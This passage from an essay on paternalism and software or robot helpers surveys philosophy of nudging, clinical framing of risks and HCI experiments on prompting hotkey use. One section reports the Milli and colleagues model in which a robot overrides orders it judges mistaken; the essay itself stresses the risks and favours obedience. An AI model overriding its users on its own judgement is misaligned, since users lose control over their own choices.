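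Sunstein separates Mary's case from two easier ones. In one, people already have a clear preference and only need help working out how to satisfy it, like the worker who wants to save time. In the other, they have a self-control problem and would welcome help with it, as may be true of a patient who means to take his evening pill but doesn't get up from the sofa. Sunstein accepts that the test doesn't pick out one answer for Mary. It may not pick one out for a robot that moves the cups to a nearer cupboard either. After a month the owner likes the new place, but she might have gone on liking the old one.

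Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a broader version of the objection in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). Friedrich Hayek had argued that central planners can't run an economy because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people, and Rizzo and Whitman make the same argument against well-meaning policymakers. Their later chapter, *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking* (2019), lists what a paternalist would have to know, including people's true preferences, how biased they are, how they already correct for their biases, how those biases interact and how much people differ.

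A helper can easily overlook the ways people already correct for their own mistakes. A patient may keep his pills beside the kettle so that he sees them when he makes tea. If a carer's robot tidies them into a cabinet, it removes his reminder, and a new alarm may only replace it.

An inconsistency in someone's choices doesn't reveal what she truly wants. If she is impatient about money she could have today but patient about money due next month, that doesn't make the patient choice the real one and the impatient choice a lapse. Whitman and Rizzo (2015), in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, argue that even if the inconsistency were irrational, it wouldn't justify an outsider in choosing between the two.

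Sunstein has argued that behavioural economics can, or plausibly could, overcome the knowledge problem. In *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics*, Rizzo and Whitman reply that generalities can't settle this. A helper is somewhat better placed than a government. It deals with one person, so it doesn't have to account for differences between people, and it can ask her, which may reveal the kettle. But asking doesn't help with Mary, whose sincere answer would depend on which plan she already had.

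### Forcing people to do what they want

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) defends coercion on the grounds that people are often bad at choosing means to their own ends, and that telling them so doesn't make them much better at it. A smoker who wants to live to see her grandchildren grow up isn't getting what she wants from her freedom to buy cigarettes. Conly would ban cigarettes rather than rely on nudges, because nudges don't work on everyone and, in her view, aren't obviously more respectful than an open prohibition.

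However, she accepts the rule only if it serves the person's own long-term aims, works, does more good than harm, and can't be replaced by a less burdensome measure that works as well. These conditions exclude most interference with inefficient habits. For example, removing the menu would save the worker a few minutes a day but annoy her, and a fading reminder might be enough.

Arneson defends coercion by arguing that restrictions on freedom differ in degree. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every detail of life both restrict people for their own good, but the seat-belt law takes away much less freedom. He thinks it is fanatical to refuse to interfere when the loss of freedom is slight and the harm prevented is enormous. He adds that people differ in how well they choose, partly because of genes and upbringing they didn't pick. A rule against all paternalism may appeal more to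 those who choose well.

Dworkin describes a Kantian reply that overruling a competent adult treats her as a mere means to her own good, however much good it does. A designer who finds that too abstract still faces the knowledge problem, which is most serious when the helper overrules someone. If a nudge doesn't suit her, she can ignore it, and the designer can see from her choice that something is wrong. But if the helper blocks her usual method, the designer can't see that she would have gone back to it.

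### When the person cares only about the result

Mill thought a person's own way of arranging his life was best "because it is his own mode", even if it wasn't the best in itself. This is hard to believe about opening a menu, particularly if the worker says she only wants the file saved. Some of his reasons in the chapter on individuality apply better than others to a case this small.

One reason is that a way of life has to suit the person living it, as Mill argues by comparing it to a coat or a pair of boots. If the worker has no trouble with the keys, the new method suits her as well as the old one did.

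Another reason not to interfere is Mill's belief that choosing strengthens judgement and self-control, as use strengthens muscles. But he also wrote that someone who does a thing because it is the custom "makes no choice" and gets no practice. The same seems true of a personal habit that someone has never thought about. A helper that shows the worker both methods and lets her pick gives her more practice than one that leaves her alone, so this argument is a stronger reason to let her choose than to preserve her habit.

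A person who says that only the result matters keeps her authority, because she has made a decision about the method and a helper that switches methods is carrying it out. But her permission covers only what she meant by the result. A man might say he wants to finish the crossword, but if a helper fills in the last ten answers, he loses the chance to solve them himself. People rarely mention what they take for granted, such as doing the puzzle themselves or being able to find the file the next day. The helper could do the task the new way once and ask whether anything is missing, and she should be able to change her mind without giving a reason.

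Mill would go further. He thinks it would be a loss to replace people with automatons that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, because it matters what kind of people do the work as well as what work gets done. That is persuasive about raising a child or practising a craft, but for saving a file, the worker's own view that the method doesn't matter seems good enough.

### Nudges in the consulting room

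Doctors have argued for years about nudging patients, where more is at stake than a few seconds of lost time. *"Nudge" in the clinical consultation* (Aggarwal, Davies and Sullivan, 2014) describes two imaginary patients with breast cancer. Eve, who is 42, has an aggressive tumour and would benefit from chemotherapy, but she watched her mother suffer through it and doesn't want it. Jennifer, who is 60, has a mild tumour and insists on chemotherapy that would almost certainly do her no good.

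The doctor tells Eve that she has an 85% chance of avoiding a serious infection, but tells Jennifer that 15% of patients get an infection that puts them in hospital. The doctor also tells Eve that chemotherapy doubles her chance of being alive in ten years, and tells Jennifer that 99 out of 100 women like her would get no benefit. Each statement may be accurate, but the doctor chose wording that favours the recommended treatment.

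Critics say that this kind of nudge bypasses the patient's reasoning. It uses a bias rather than correcting one, since 85% safe and 15% unsafe are the same fact and shouldn't lead to different decisions. Aggarwal and colleagues reply that fear and grief have already distorted the patient's reasoning, and that doctors have a duty to try to correct it. They add that a doctor has to word the figures somehow.

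The objection doesn't apply to reminders and warning labels, which give people something to reason with, but it applies better to automatic enrolment, which works because people tend to leave things as they are. Dworkin also objects that when inertia leads to a good outcome, people learn nothing about their inertia, and the outcome may even reinforce it.

Aggarwal and colleagues think openness largely answers the charge of manipulation. The doctor can say that she is presenting the information in a particular way to explain why she recommends the treatment. Disclosure doesn't seem to stop nudges from working. Dworkin cites a 2014 study by Loewenstein and colleagues on end-of-life care, in which a default had just as much effect after people learned that someone had chosen it because defaults usually influence choices.

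People may have gone along with the default because they approved of it, but they may also have done so because knowing about an influence doesn't make it easier to resist, which would make that finding less reassuring. In *Self++*, a design framework for AI helpers in virtual and augmented reality, Piumsomboon (2026) draws on a common philosophical division of manipulation into trickery, pressure and bypassing someone's reasoning. He relies on transparency only against trickery. Against pressure, he wants people to be able to refuse and reverse what the helper does, and against bypassing, he wants help that strengthens their own deliberation. Instead of announcing the nudge, Eve's doctor can more simply tell her that 85 patients in 100 avoid a serious infection and 15 don't, which leaves no slanted wording to disclose.

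Jennifer's case also shows the difference between refusing to help and interfering. English law lets doctors refuse to give a treatment that would do harm, even if the patient demands it. Jennifer loses an option, but nobody has done anything to her body against her will. This distinction is less clear when a helper is someone's only means of acting. If a robot arm won't fetch the left-hand bottle, then in practice the man can't have it.

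### Options that are close to equal

Raskoff (2022), in *Nudges and hard choices*, argues that calling a nudge harmless because the options are about equally good conflates two situations. The person may be indifferent, so that any small advantage would settle her choice. Or she may prefer each option in some ways and not have decided how to weigh them. Raskoff suggests telling these apart by improving one option slightly. If a person torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher is still torn after medical salaries rise by 1%, she isn't indifferent.

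Raskoff calls these hard choices, and thinks people settle them by deciding what matters more to them, which partly determines what kind of person they will be. A nudge can take away the chance to make that decision. A student whose adviser has already signed her up for pre-medical courses may drift into medicine without ever choosing it.

Raskoff tests this on research by Scott Halpern and colleagues, in which seriously ill patients filled in forms about their future care. Patients chose comfort-oriented care significantly more often when it was the default, and chose life-extending care more often when that was the default. None changed their answers when the researchers later told them about the defaults. Moti Gorin and colleagues concluded that nudges towards a patient's best interests are especially suitable when the patient has no settled preference. Raskoff draws the opposite conclusion,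 because these patients still have something important to decide. Their contentment doesn't settle the matter, since Mary too would have been content with either health plan.

Raskoff doesn't extend the worry to small choices. She sees no serious objection to a restaurant handing out its healthy menu first, even if a customer is torn between oatmeal and pancakes. Most habits that a helper notices are closer in importance to breakfast than to end-of-life care. If two ways of saving a file are nearly equal, a nudge does little harm but also little good, so the helper might as well leave the habit alone. For the rare habit that is part of a larger question, such as an old man's refusal to use a stairlift, a nudge to stop and think is easier to defend than a nudge towards an answer.

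### When a robot does better by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models part of this dispute mathematically. In the model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot either follows each one or does something else. The robot has no aims of its own and tries to get the person what she values. She knows what she values but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot has to work out her values from her orders.

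Each action has features, such as how long it takes and how much noise it makes. Her values are weights on those features, and the worth of an action, U(a), is the weighted sum. Her orders follow the noisy-choice formula, so her mistakes are random lapses. Milli and colleagues then measure how much the robot gains by using its own judgement:

Δ = E[U(robot's action) − U(ordered action)]

For a robot that always obeys, the two actions are the same and Δ is zero. A robot can therefore improve on her orders only by sometimes disobeying them. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse in expectation than an obedient one. This robot averages over all the values that fit her past orders and picks the action that is best on that average. It ends up always obeying only if she never gives a wrong order.

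A robot that remembers a person's past orders can serve her better than one that only obeys the latest. Suppose a woman has asked for a mug on forty mornings and today asks for a vase, which stands on the same shelf. An obedient robot brings the vase, while a robot that has learned what she uses at breakfast brings the mug. The more erratic she is, the more the robot's learning helps in the long run, but the longer the learning takes, because her orders carry less information about what she wants.

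All this assumes that the robot's list of features is complete. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots irrelevant extra features and left out relevant ones for others. The robots with extra features became more obedient and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Those with missing features became less obedient than they should have been, and Δ could fall below zero, so the person would have been better off with the robot that always obeyed.

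A small example from their proofs shows how serious this problem can be. A robot that pushes a wheelchair has three routes to choose from and scores them only on speed and smoothness. The first route scores −1 on both, the second 0 on both and the third +1 on both. The third route wins if the passenger's weights sum to a positive number, and the first wins if the sum is negative. No weights make the middle route the single best choice. The passenger may ask for it every day because it passes the garden, but the robot has no feature for gardens, so it will treat every request as an error.

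Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first several orders (ten in the simulations) regardless of its own calculations. For each order, it checks whether values estimated from that order alone would have led it to choose the ordered action. If they often wouldn't have, the robot's model is probably missing features that matter to the person, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing and just as well when none were.

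The result supports correcting habits less than it seems to, because the noisy-choice formula treats a steady habit as a preference. If such a robot saw the worker use the menu 95 times in 100, it might "correct" the five times she tried the hotkey. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't noisy in this simple way. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their model supports querying an unusual order at most, so it doesn't justify overruling a settled routine.

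### Facts that change the answer

When a habit harms others, the debate about paternalism doesn't apply, because the reason for interfering is no longer the person's own good. Mill would punish a police officer for being drunk on duty but nobody simply for being drunk. He required a definite harm, a definite risk of harm, or the breach of a duty to particular people. He knew that almost anything a person does affects somebody, and he didn't think vague or indirect effects were enough to justify interfering. By this standard, the helper can take into account a colleague who can't start work until the file arrives, but not a general wish for a more productive office.

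When people share a task, each has some legitimate interest in how the other does it. Someone who always lets go of a heavy table early could hurt whoever is holding the other end. A robot that predicts this may take the weight or stop the lift without first working out the person's true preferences.

Reduced capacity weakens the case for leaving people alone, but only for the decisions it affects. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets others decide for a patient, in her best interests, when she lacks the capacity to make a specific decision. Aggarwal and colleagues stress that patients who have capacity may make choices that seem unwise. A diagnosis of dementia is therefore not enough to determine whether a helper may interfere. A woman with dementia may be able to choose which cup she drinks from but unable to remember whether she has taken her tablets. A dispenser that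 stays locked after the evening dose protects her from a mistake she can't detect, but that reason doesn't justify a robot that keeps swapping her cup for a lighter one.

Dementia also limits what explanation can achieve. *Internal and external paternalism* distinguishes between people who could come to recognise a reason by thinking it over and people who couldn't. A helper should try explaining to the first group. With the second, it may have to act without agreement, which gives it more reason to keep as much of the person's familiar routine as it can. A long routine the person knows by heart may be easier for them than a short new one.

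Overriding a person's current wish can be a service to her if she asked for it earlier. Suppose the worker asks the software on Monday to disable her menu for a month so that she learns the hotkeys. On Friday, with a report due in ten minutes, she wants the menu back. Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires a lack of consent, and she consented on Monday. Feinberg also thought that a person's past choices could bind her later. Mill agreed that people should generally keep their agreements, but he refused to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because it would end the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choice. The software could let the worker cancel at any time after a short pause. For something more tempting than a menu, it might delay the cancellation until the next morning, provided she agreed to that at the start.

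A helper that overrides someone because she'll be grateful later is relying on consent she hasn't given. In Arneson's example, young people take up smoking because it suits their self-image, even though they know that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, their future regret doesn't justify stopping them, because the choice is theirs to make now.

The person's choice and the helper's interference both need less justification when they are reversible, since she can recover from a small mistake and undo what the helper did. But being able to undo a change helps only if people do it. Aggarwal and colleagues distinguish nominal from effective freedom of choice, and note that few people leave schemes that enrol them automatically. If a helper changes a setting on the grounds that the user can change it back, it should tell her about the change and show her how to reverse it.

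Finally, the company behind the helper may profit from the change. Steering a worker towards a paid feature to raise revenue isn't paternalism on Dworkin's definition, because it isn't done for her good. But the techniques are the same, and she can't tell which motive is behind them. Mill thought people should be free to give each other almost any advice, and had doubts only when the adviser gains from it. He didn't want to ban the sale of alcohol, but he considered the sellers' interest in drunkenness a real evil that justified restrictions on them.

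A paid feature may also save her time, so a ban on profitable suggestions would be too strict. The helper can mention the feature along with its price and who receives the money. Changing the default is harder to justify, because it is most effective on people who never read the explanation.

### Where the positions give different verdicts

All these positions would let a helper tell the worker about a hotkey she has never heard of. They start to disagree once she knows about it, agrees it is better and carries on as before. Mill would let the helper raise it again. Feinberg's view gives no reason to go further, because her choice is voluntary enough for such a small loss. Thaler and Sunstein would let the designer rearrange the menu so that she sees the hotkey first. Conly's conditions would rule out disabling the menu only because so little is at stake. If the habit were carrying pans of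 boiling water with an unsteady hand, and the man knew the risk and had turned down every safer method, Conly could accept a robot that refuses to let go of the pan, but the others would object.

A second disagreement is over whether later gratitude counts in favour of interfering. If the man with the pan would be grateful a year from now, Conly can count that in favour of stopping him, as a sign of his long-term aims, but Feinberg can't. Sugden would ask whether the gratitude shows that the helper was right, or only that people get used to what happens to them.

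Defenders of defaults, Mill and Raskoff also disagree about whether the method of influence matters when the person endorses the result. Defenders of defaults think it matters little, as long as the designer is open about them. Mill's list of permitted measures includes advice and persuasion but nothing that works through inertia. Raskoff would allow a nudge about breakfast but worry about one that influences a decision that shapes someone's life.

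In practice, the most important disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof when nobody is sure what the person wants. Rizzo and Whitman put it on whoever wants to interfere, and Milli and colleagues reach a similar default for robots whose model of the person may be incomplete. Arneson's argument favors the opposite default when the possible harm is very large and the interference is slight, as when a robot holds on to a hot pan for two seconds and asks the man whether he has a firm grip.

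## Working out whether a change repays its cost, and which prompts work

Suppose the helper may tell the worker about the hotkey. Reading the message takes a little time and learning the keys takes more, so she could lose time overall if she hardly ever uses the command. Before speaking up, the helper has to estimate how much time the change would save her, how long she would take to learn it and how likely she is to act on the suggestion.

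### Why a better method is slower at first

People improve quickly when they start practising a task, and then more and more slowly. Psychologists call this pattern the power law of practice. In its simplest form, the time someone takes on the nth attempt is

T(n) = T(1) · n^(−b)

where b is a positive number that sets the rate of improvement. If a first attempt takes 10 seconds and b is 0.3, the tenth takes 5 seconds and the hundredth takes 2.5.

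*Dips and Ceilings* (Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues, 2011) puts two of these curves side by side to describe what happens when someone changes method. After years with the menu, the worker is on the flat part of her first curve. When she switches to hotkeys, she starts at the beginning of a second one, so her performance dips that day even if hotkeys will eventually be faster. The paper uses the curves as a rough picture and doesn't fit them to data.

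The dip is deeper when the new method has less in common with the old one. Pressing keys is nothing like pointing at a menu, and often only some commands have hotkeys. A marking menu avoids much of this problem by arranging commands around the cursor like slices of a pie. A beginner who reads the labels and drags right for Print makes the same movement that an expert makes without looking.

When the worker decides whether to switch, she also doesn't yet know how much switching will slow her down at first. If she expects hotkeys to be hard to learn, she may never start, even if she would have learned them in an afternoon.

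### When the lost time comes back

The break-even point is the number of uses after which the better method has repaid the time lost in learning it:

N* = L / (T_old − T_new)

T_old is the time per use with the familiar method, and T_new is the time per use with the new one once she has learned it. L is the time lost in learning, including the time spent looking up the hotkey and the extra seconds each slow attempt takes beyond T_new.

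If the menu takes 4 seconds, the hotkey takes 2 seconds and learning the hotkey takes 60 seconds, the worker makes up the learning time after 60 / (4 − 2) = 30 uses. That takes three days at ten uses a day, but two and a half years at one use a month, by which time she may have a different job or different software. The times per use are close to those in a pilot study by Grossman and colleagues, where people took an average of 5.2 seconds to select an item with the menu and 2.3 seconds without it.

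The new method becomes faster than the old one well before it makes up the time spent learning it. Suppose the worker's first attempt takes 22 seconds because she has to look up the keys, and each further attempt removes a third of the excess over 2 seconds. The excess adds up to 20 + 13.3 + 8.9 + …, or 60 seconds. From the seventh use onwards, the hotkey is quicker than the menu, which takes 4 seconds, but she is behind overall until the thirtieth. If she judges the hotkey after three tries, which take about 22, 15 and 11 seconds, she could reasonably conclude that it's useless.

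The formula holds only if she remembers what she has learned. Someone who uses a command once a month may forget its hotkey between uses, and if she needs more than 2 extra seconds to recall it each time, she never recovers the time she spent learning it. If she presses the wrong keys and needs 30 seconds to undo the mistake, she loses the time saved by fifteen correct uses.

### What a prompt adds to the cost

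So far the worker has learned the hotkey for certain. In practice, many people will read a suggestion and ignore it. Let p be the chance that a person takes it up, c the time each prompt costs her and k the number of prompts. Over N future uses, the expected gain is

p · [N · (T_old − T_new) − L] − k · c

and the number of uses needed to break even rises to

N = (L + k · c / p) / (T_old − T_new)

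Suppose each prompt takes 5 seconds, one person in ten eventually adopts the suggestion, and the helper shows everyone the same number of prompts.

| Prompts per person | Uses to break even | At ten uses a day | At one use a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and she learns anyway | 30 | 3 days | 2.5 years |
| One | 55 | 5.5 days | about 4.5 years |
| Twenty | 530 | 53 days | about 44 years |

A single prompt is still worthwhile for a command that people use every day. Twenty prompts are hard to justify unless they also persuade more people. If half the users took up the suggestion, twenty prompts would break even after 130 uses. These figures are averages over everyone who sees the prompts. When only one person in ten takes up the suggestion, that person saves time and the other nine lose it.

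Interface designers have long weighed the value of help against the chance that nobody wants it. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed that software should act on its own only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read a person's incoming email, estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting, and could open her calendar and fill in an appointment.

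The rule compares four outcomes, because the person either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. If p is the probability that she wants it, the expected value of acting is

p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

and the expected value of doing nothing has the same form. Here u is how good each outcome is for her. The two are equal at some threshold probability, and the program should act only above it.

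In the hotkey example, saying nothing has a value of zero. A prompt that takes c seconds of her time has a value of −c if she ignores it and V − c if she acts on it, where V is the time the hotkey saves her minus the time she spends learning it. The prompt is therefore worthwhile if the chance that she acts on it is above c / V. If she'll use the command another 100 times, V is 200 − 60 = 140 seconds, so a 5-second prompt is worthwhile if that chance is at least about 4%. If the prompt makes her lose her train of thought and she loses a minute, the threshold rises to 43%. With only 40 uses left, V is 20 seconds, so a prompt that takes a minute of her time is never worthwhile.

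Horvitz recognises that the more absorbed someone is in another task, the more an unwanted interruption disrupts her, so the program should be surer that she wants help before it interrupts. If she is rushed, it may not need to be as sure, because missing out on help she wants then does her more harm.

The program can also ask first. A question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action but helps less than doing the right thing immediately. Suppose acting scores 1 if the user wants it and 0 if she doesn't, doing nothing scores the reverse, and asking scores 0.8 either way. If p is the probability that she wants the action, the program should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. LookOut let users set these two thresholds.

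Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before turning to their calendars. They took longer with longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut based the delay before its offer on the message's length. Similarly, a helper could wait to suggest a hotkey until the worker has saved her file and stopped typing.

### When people stop listening

People who see too much useless advice learn to ignore useful advice as well, which researchers call alert fatigue. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, give the example of a driver whose car warns her about collisions every time she pulls into her own garage. She may start to ignore the warnings, including one she needs on an unfamiliar street. The formula with k prompts leaves out this effect because it assigns the same burden to the twentieth prompt as to the first.

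They built a mathematical model of this process. A simulated user faces familiar situations, in which she always decides correctly on her own, and unfamiliar ones, in which she is right only 30% of the time. The helper's advice is always correct, but she follows it only with probability θ, which represents her engagement. After redundant advice, meaning advice she didn't need, her engagement falls:

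θ_next = 0.7 · θ

If the advice saves her from a mistake, or she makes a mistake without it, her engagement recovers:

θ_next = θ + 0.3 · (1 − θ)

Someone who starts out following all advice has a 17% chance of following the next piece after five redundant ones, because each redundant piece multiplies that chance by 0.7 (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

In Steyvers and Mayer's simulation of 100 decisions, the user got 85% right with constant advice and 77% with none. With a helper that planned ahead and stayed silent in familiar situations, the user got 91% right. But when Steyvers and Mayer lowered the user's unaided accuracy in familiar situations to 80% or less, the best policy was to advise every time.

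Horvitz's rule needs someone to decide in advance how bad it is to over-advise. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, over-advising is bad because the user ignores later advice. But they had no data from real people, and they assumed that users can tell whether they would have been right without help, so a designer can't use their percentages to decide how many reminders are too many. The model does give a reason to treat reminding a worker about a hotkey she already uses as worse than wasting 5 seconds, because the reminder may also make her less likely to read the next suggestion.

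Prompts differ in how badly they interrupt. In *Skillometers*, Malacria, Scarr and colleagues (2013) distinguish a shift of focus, such as a glance at the corner of the screen, from a breakdown, which forces someone to turn to a new activity. They say Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, caused breakdowns, and that people quickly abandoned it after a few badly timed interruptions. But a prompt that never draws attention can't help someone who doesn't know she needs it. Malacria and colleagues suggest a small display that stays in the corner and gives details only on request.

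### Moving things people have already learned

A helper can also change the interface, for example by moving a button to where the worker will reach it sooner. This can save her from having to learn a new method, but it breaks any habit she has built around the old position.

*Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits* (Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people gain from interface habits and lose without them. Nineteen people looked at pictures on a laptop and pressed an arrow key to show whether the correct name was on the left or the right. In the first 80 trials, the names changed sides at random. In the next 80, each name stayed on one side, so people could learn where to find it. Then the names changed sides at random again. The average response time fell from 1,158 milliseconds to 722 and then rose to 1,184. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.6%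 and then fell to 92.4%.

A second experiment ran on people's own phones. About five times a day, a box appeared with instructions to tap one of two pictures. Each phase lasted at least 22 days. Among the 12 people in the analysis, responses took 2,488 milliseconds on average in the first phase, 2,105 when the positions were stable and 2,409 when they weren't. Accuracy didn't change significantly.

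On the phones, losing the habit slowed each choice by about 0.3 seconds, or only half a minute in total over 22 days. The drop in accuracy in the laboratory could matter more if a wrong choice deletes a file. But these figures don't quite measure the effect of moving a button once, because the positions kept changing throughout the last phase and nobody could form a new habit.

The experiments are more informative about a helper that keeps rearranging things. A menu that reorders itself after every use may put the most likely command at the top, but the worker has to read it each time because she can't learn where anything is. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a more cautious method. It uses models of human behaviour to plan a sequence of changes, treats surprise and relearning as drawbacks, and leaves the interface alone when no change would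 help.

If a large change is worthwhile, people may cope with it better in stages. In *On User Behaviour Adaptation Under Interface Change* (Rosman, Ramamoorthy and colleagues, 2014), people steered a ball through mazes with a keyboard. Each press of an arrow key moved the ball 20 pixels. The most powerful controls required an awkward sequence of four keys but moved it 120 pixels, or 30 per press. People who switched straight to these controls were much slower at first, but after practising on 20 mazes they were faster than they had been with the arrows.

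Another group spent those 20 practice mazes on intermediate controls, which moved the ball 80 pixels with three keys. The first two keys of each sequence matched the harder version. This group had a much smaller dip and ended up about as fast. A helper could similarly teach Ctrl-Shift-S for "Save as" to someone who already uses Ctrl-S, before suggesting a hotkey unlike any she knows.

A third group used both the arrow keys and the hardest controls in every round, then chose between them for a test maze. It took about nine rounds for the hardest controls to become faster on average, and about ten for 80% of the group to choose them. Even then, the group hadn't made up the time they had lost. Rosman and colleagues think impatient users would give up on a good interface during this period, which is plausible, but they assumed this rather than observed it.

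### Which prompts get people to switch

Several experiments have tested prompts on people choosing commands. The prompts ranged from a message that fades by itself to a menu that won't work, and the more forceful ones didn't always do better.

Scarr and colleagues tested a gentle prompt with a program called Blur. When someone clicks a button such as Align Left, Blur displays the command's name in a translucent strip at the top of the screen, which starts to shrink away after a second. The next time, they can press Escape, type "al" and press Return instead. Twenty people repeated a short editing task in PowerPoint 12 times, using whatever method they liked. Eleven used Blur in the first trial, 19 had used it by the third and all 20 had by the fifth, although Scarr and colleagues write in their introduction that all 20 switched within three. Times rose only slightly, from 20.5 seconds just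 before the switch to 20.9 just after.

None of the 20 participants tried PowerPoint's built-in Alt shortcuts, although several used Ctrl shortcuts they already knew. The Alt shortcuts are hard to remember (Align Left is Alt followed by H, G, A and L), whereas Blur uses the command's name. But the comparison also favoured Blur, because participants had a two-minute introduction to it just beforehand but got instructions for the Alt shortcuts only at the end. Only 35% had heard of the Alt shortcuts before the experiment.

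People switched to Blur early but didn't save time at first. When Blur was optional, they averaged 9.9 seconds per task, compared with 9.7 when they had only the normal PowerPoint controls. They were faster with Blur in a later round, when Scarr and colleagues asked them to use it as much as possible. By the last few repetitions of that round, they took 6.8 seconds, compared with 8.1 at the same stage with the normal controls.

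Malacria and colleagues tried showing people how much time they were losing. Their "skillometer" is a small window with a bar for each of the last six commands, red for the mouse and green for a hotkey. It shows the hotkeys, estimates how many seconds they would have saved, and has a meter that runs from "Slowpoke" to "Superstar". One reason to show these figures is that people can misjudge their own speed. Tak and colleagues had earlier found that some people avoided hotkeys they knew because they thought the toolbar was faster.

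Twenty-four people used eight commands ten times each in Apple's presentation program, Keynote. Those with the skillometer used hotkeys for 50% of their selections, compared with 28% for those without it. By the tenth repetition, the figures were 80% and 42%. But the skillometer group didn't save a significant amount of time over the 15 minutes. Hotkeys were faster than the toolbar, but people with the skillometer took longer when they used the toolbar (5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 for those without it), possibly because they were memorising hotkeys. If a hotkey needs about 30 uses to save as much time as it takes to learn, as in the worked example, ten uses are too few to show a benefit.

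Malacria and colleagues mention that a skillometer could exaggerate the savings to motivate people, but users might then lose trust in it. People also need honest figures to decide whether a change is worth their time, and someone who uses a command once a month may be right not to change.

After their pilot, Grossman and colleagues compared two stronger prompts with an ordinary menu. The 42 participants saw pictures of familiar things and selected their names, 720 times in a session of up to an hour. One group had the recorded voice that speaks the hotkeys, and another had the greyed-out menu that accepts only hotkeys. People used hotkeys without opening the menu first for 28.9% of selections with the ordinary menu, 66.6% with the voice and 72.8% with the greyed-out menu.

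Much of the difference came from getting people to start using hotkeys. Half of the 14 people with the ordinary menu never used one, compared with one person in the voice group and nobody in the greyed-out menu group. Among people who did use hotkeys, the three groups were much closer, at 68%, 72% and 72%.

Both prompts made people slower during the first 60 selections. They had caught up by the second 60 and were significantly faster from the fourth set of 60 onwards. Over the whole session of 720 selections, the average selection took 2.93 seconds with the ordinary menu, 2.62 with the voice and 2.55 with the greyed-out menu. The voice therefore saved nearly four minutes and the greyed-out menu about four and a half, even counting the slow start.

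Blocking the menu by greying it out gained little over the voice prompt. Hotkey use didn't differ significantly between the two, and the difference in time was less than a tenth of a second per selection. The error rate was higher with the voice, at 6.0%, compared with 4.2% for the greyed-out menu and 3.8% for the ordinary one. But the voice leaves the worker free to use her menu, so a designer would need a strong reason to choose the greyed-out version.

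The pilot study included two other prompts that people found less helpful. A hotkey that blinked and followed the cursor led to less hotkey use than the ordinary menu, 50% against 57%. The two-second wait after each menu selection raised hotkey use only to 59%, and people rated it 2.2 on a scale from 1 (a hindrance) to 7 (helpful). The pilot had only five participants, who all used every kind of menu, so one menu could have made them keener to use hotkeys in the others. Still, nothing in the pilot suggests that making a prompt more annoying makes it work better.

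A delay can work in a different design. Lewis (2019), in *Longer Delays in Rehearsal-based Interfaces Increase Expert Use*, tested marking menus that show their labels only after the person holds down the mouse button for a while. Lengthening the wait from 0.2 seconds to as much as 2 seconds increased successful selections from memory by up to 39%. People made somewhat more errors but didn't report detectably more frustration.

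In Lewis's experiment, someone who thought she remembered the command could skip the delay by making the same movement without the labels. In the pilot by Grossman and colleagues, the user had already clicked the right item, and waiting only showed her the hotkey again. This may explain why the first delay encouraged people and the second irritated them, though no experiment has compared the two directly. Lewis's delay still penalizes people for relying on the labels, so it goes further than a suggestion.

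### What an hour in a laboratory leaves out

These experiments compress months of use into an hour or less. In the main experiment by Grossman and colleagues, the most frequent items came up 144 times each, and participants earned more if they finished sooner. An office worker has hundreds of commands, uses most of them rarely, and gets paid the same whether she saves a file in two seconds or four. If she uses a command once a week, she'll need nearly three years to get as much practice with it as those participants got in one session.

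Laboratory testing also understates how disruptive interruptions can be. Selecting commands was the whole task, so a prompt couldn't make anyone lose track of an argument or forget a figure she was about to type. A voice that reads out hotkeys might be fine through headphones in an experiment but unbearable in an office, especially for nearby coworkers.

Grossman and colleagues also acknowledge that participants who heard a voice recommending hotkeys may have felt they were supposed to use them. Scarr and colleagues raise a similar concern, that Blur's novelty may have influenced participants, but reply that the Alt shortcuts were also new to most participants, who disliked them. That shows people weren't simply fond of anything new, but it doesn't show how many would still use Blur a month later.

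None of the experiments with Blur, the skillometer or the spoken hotkeys brought people back later to test what they remembered. Lewis cites work by Anderson and Bischof showing that a test immediately after training measures only short-term learning, and that a test a day later is a better measure of what people retain. Malacria and colleagues did have eight people use their program for a week on their own computers, but mainly to hear their opinions. Several asked for it to stop showing hotkeys they already used, as the model of alert fatigue would predict.

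To find out whether a prompt is worth the interruption, evaluators need to follow people at their real work for several weeks. Measuring hotkey use isn't enough, because the skillometer increased it without saving time. Evaluators should measure how long whole tasks take, and include people who ignored the prompt or switched it off. Otherwise the results will leave out the nine people in ten who were interrupted without benefiting.

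### When a strike closes the usual route

A strike on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. This gave Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) evidence from outside the laboratory. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, they used electronic travel card records to see what people did when the stations reopened.

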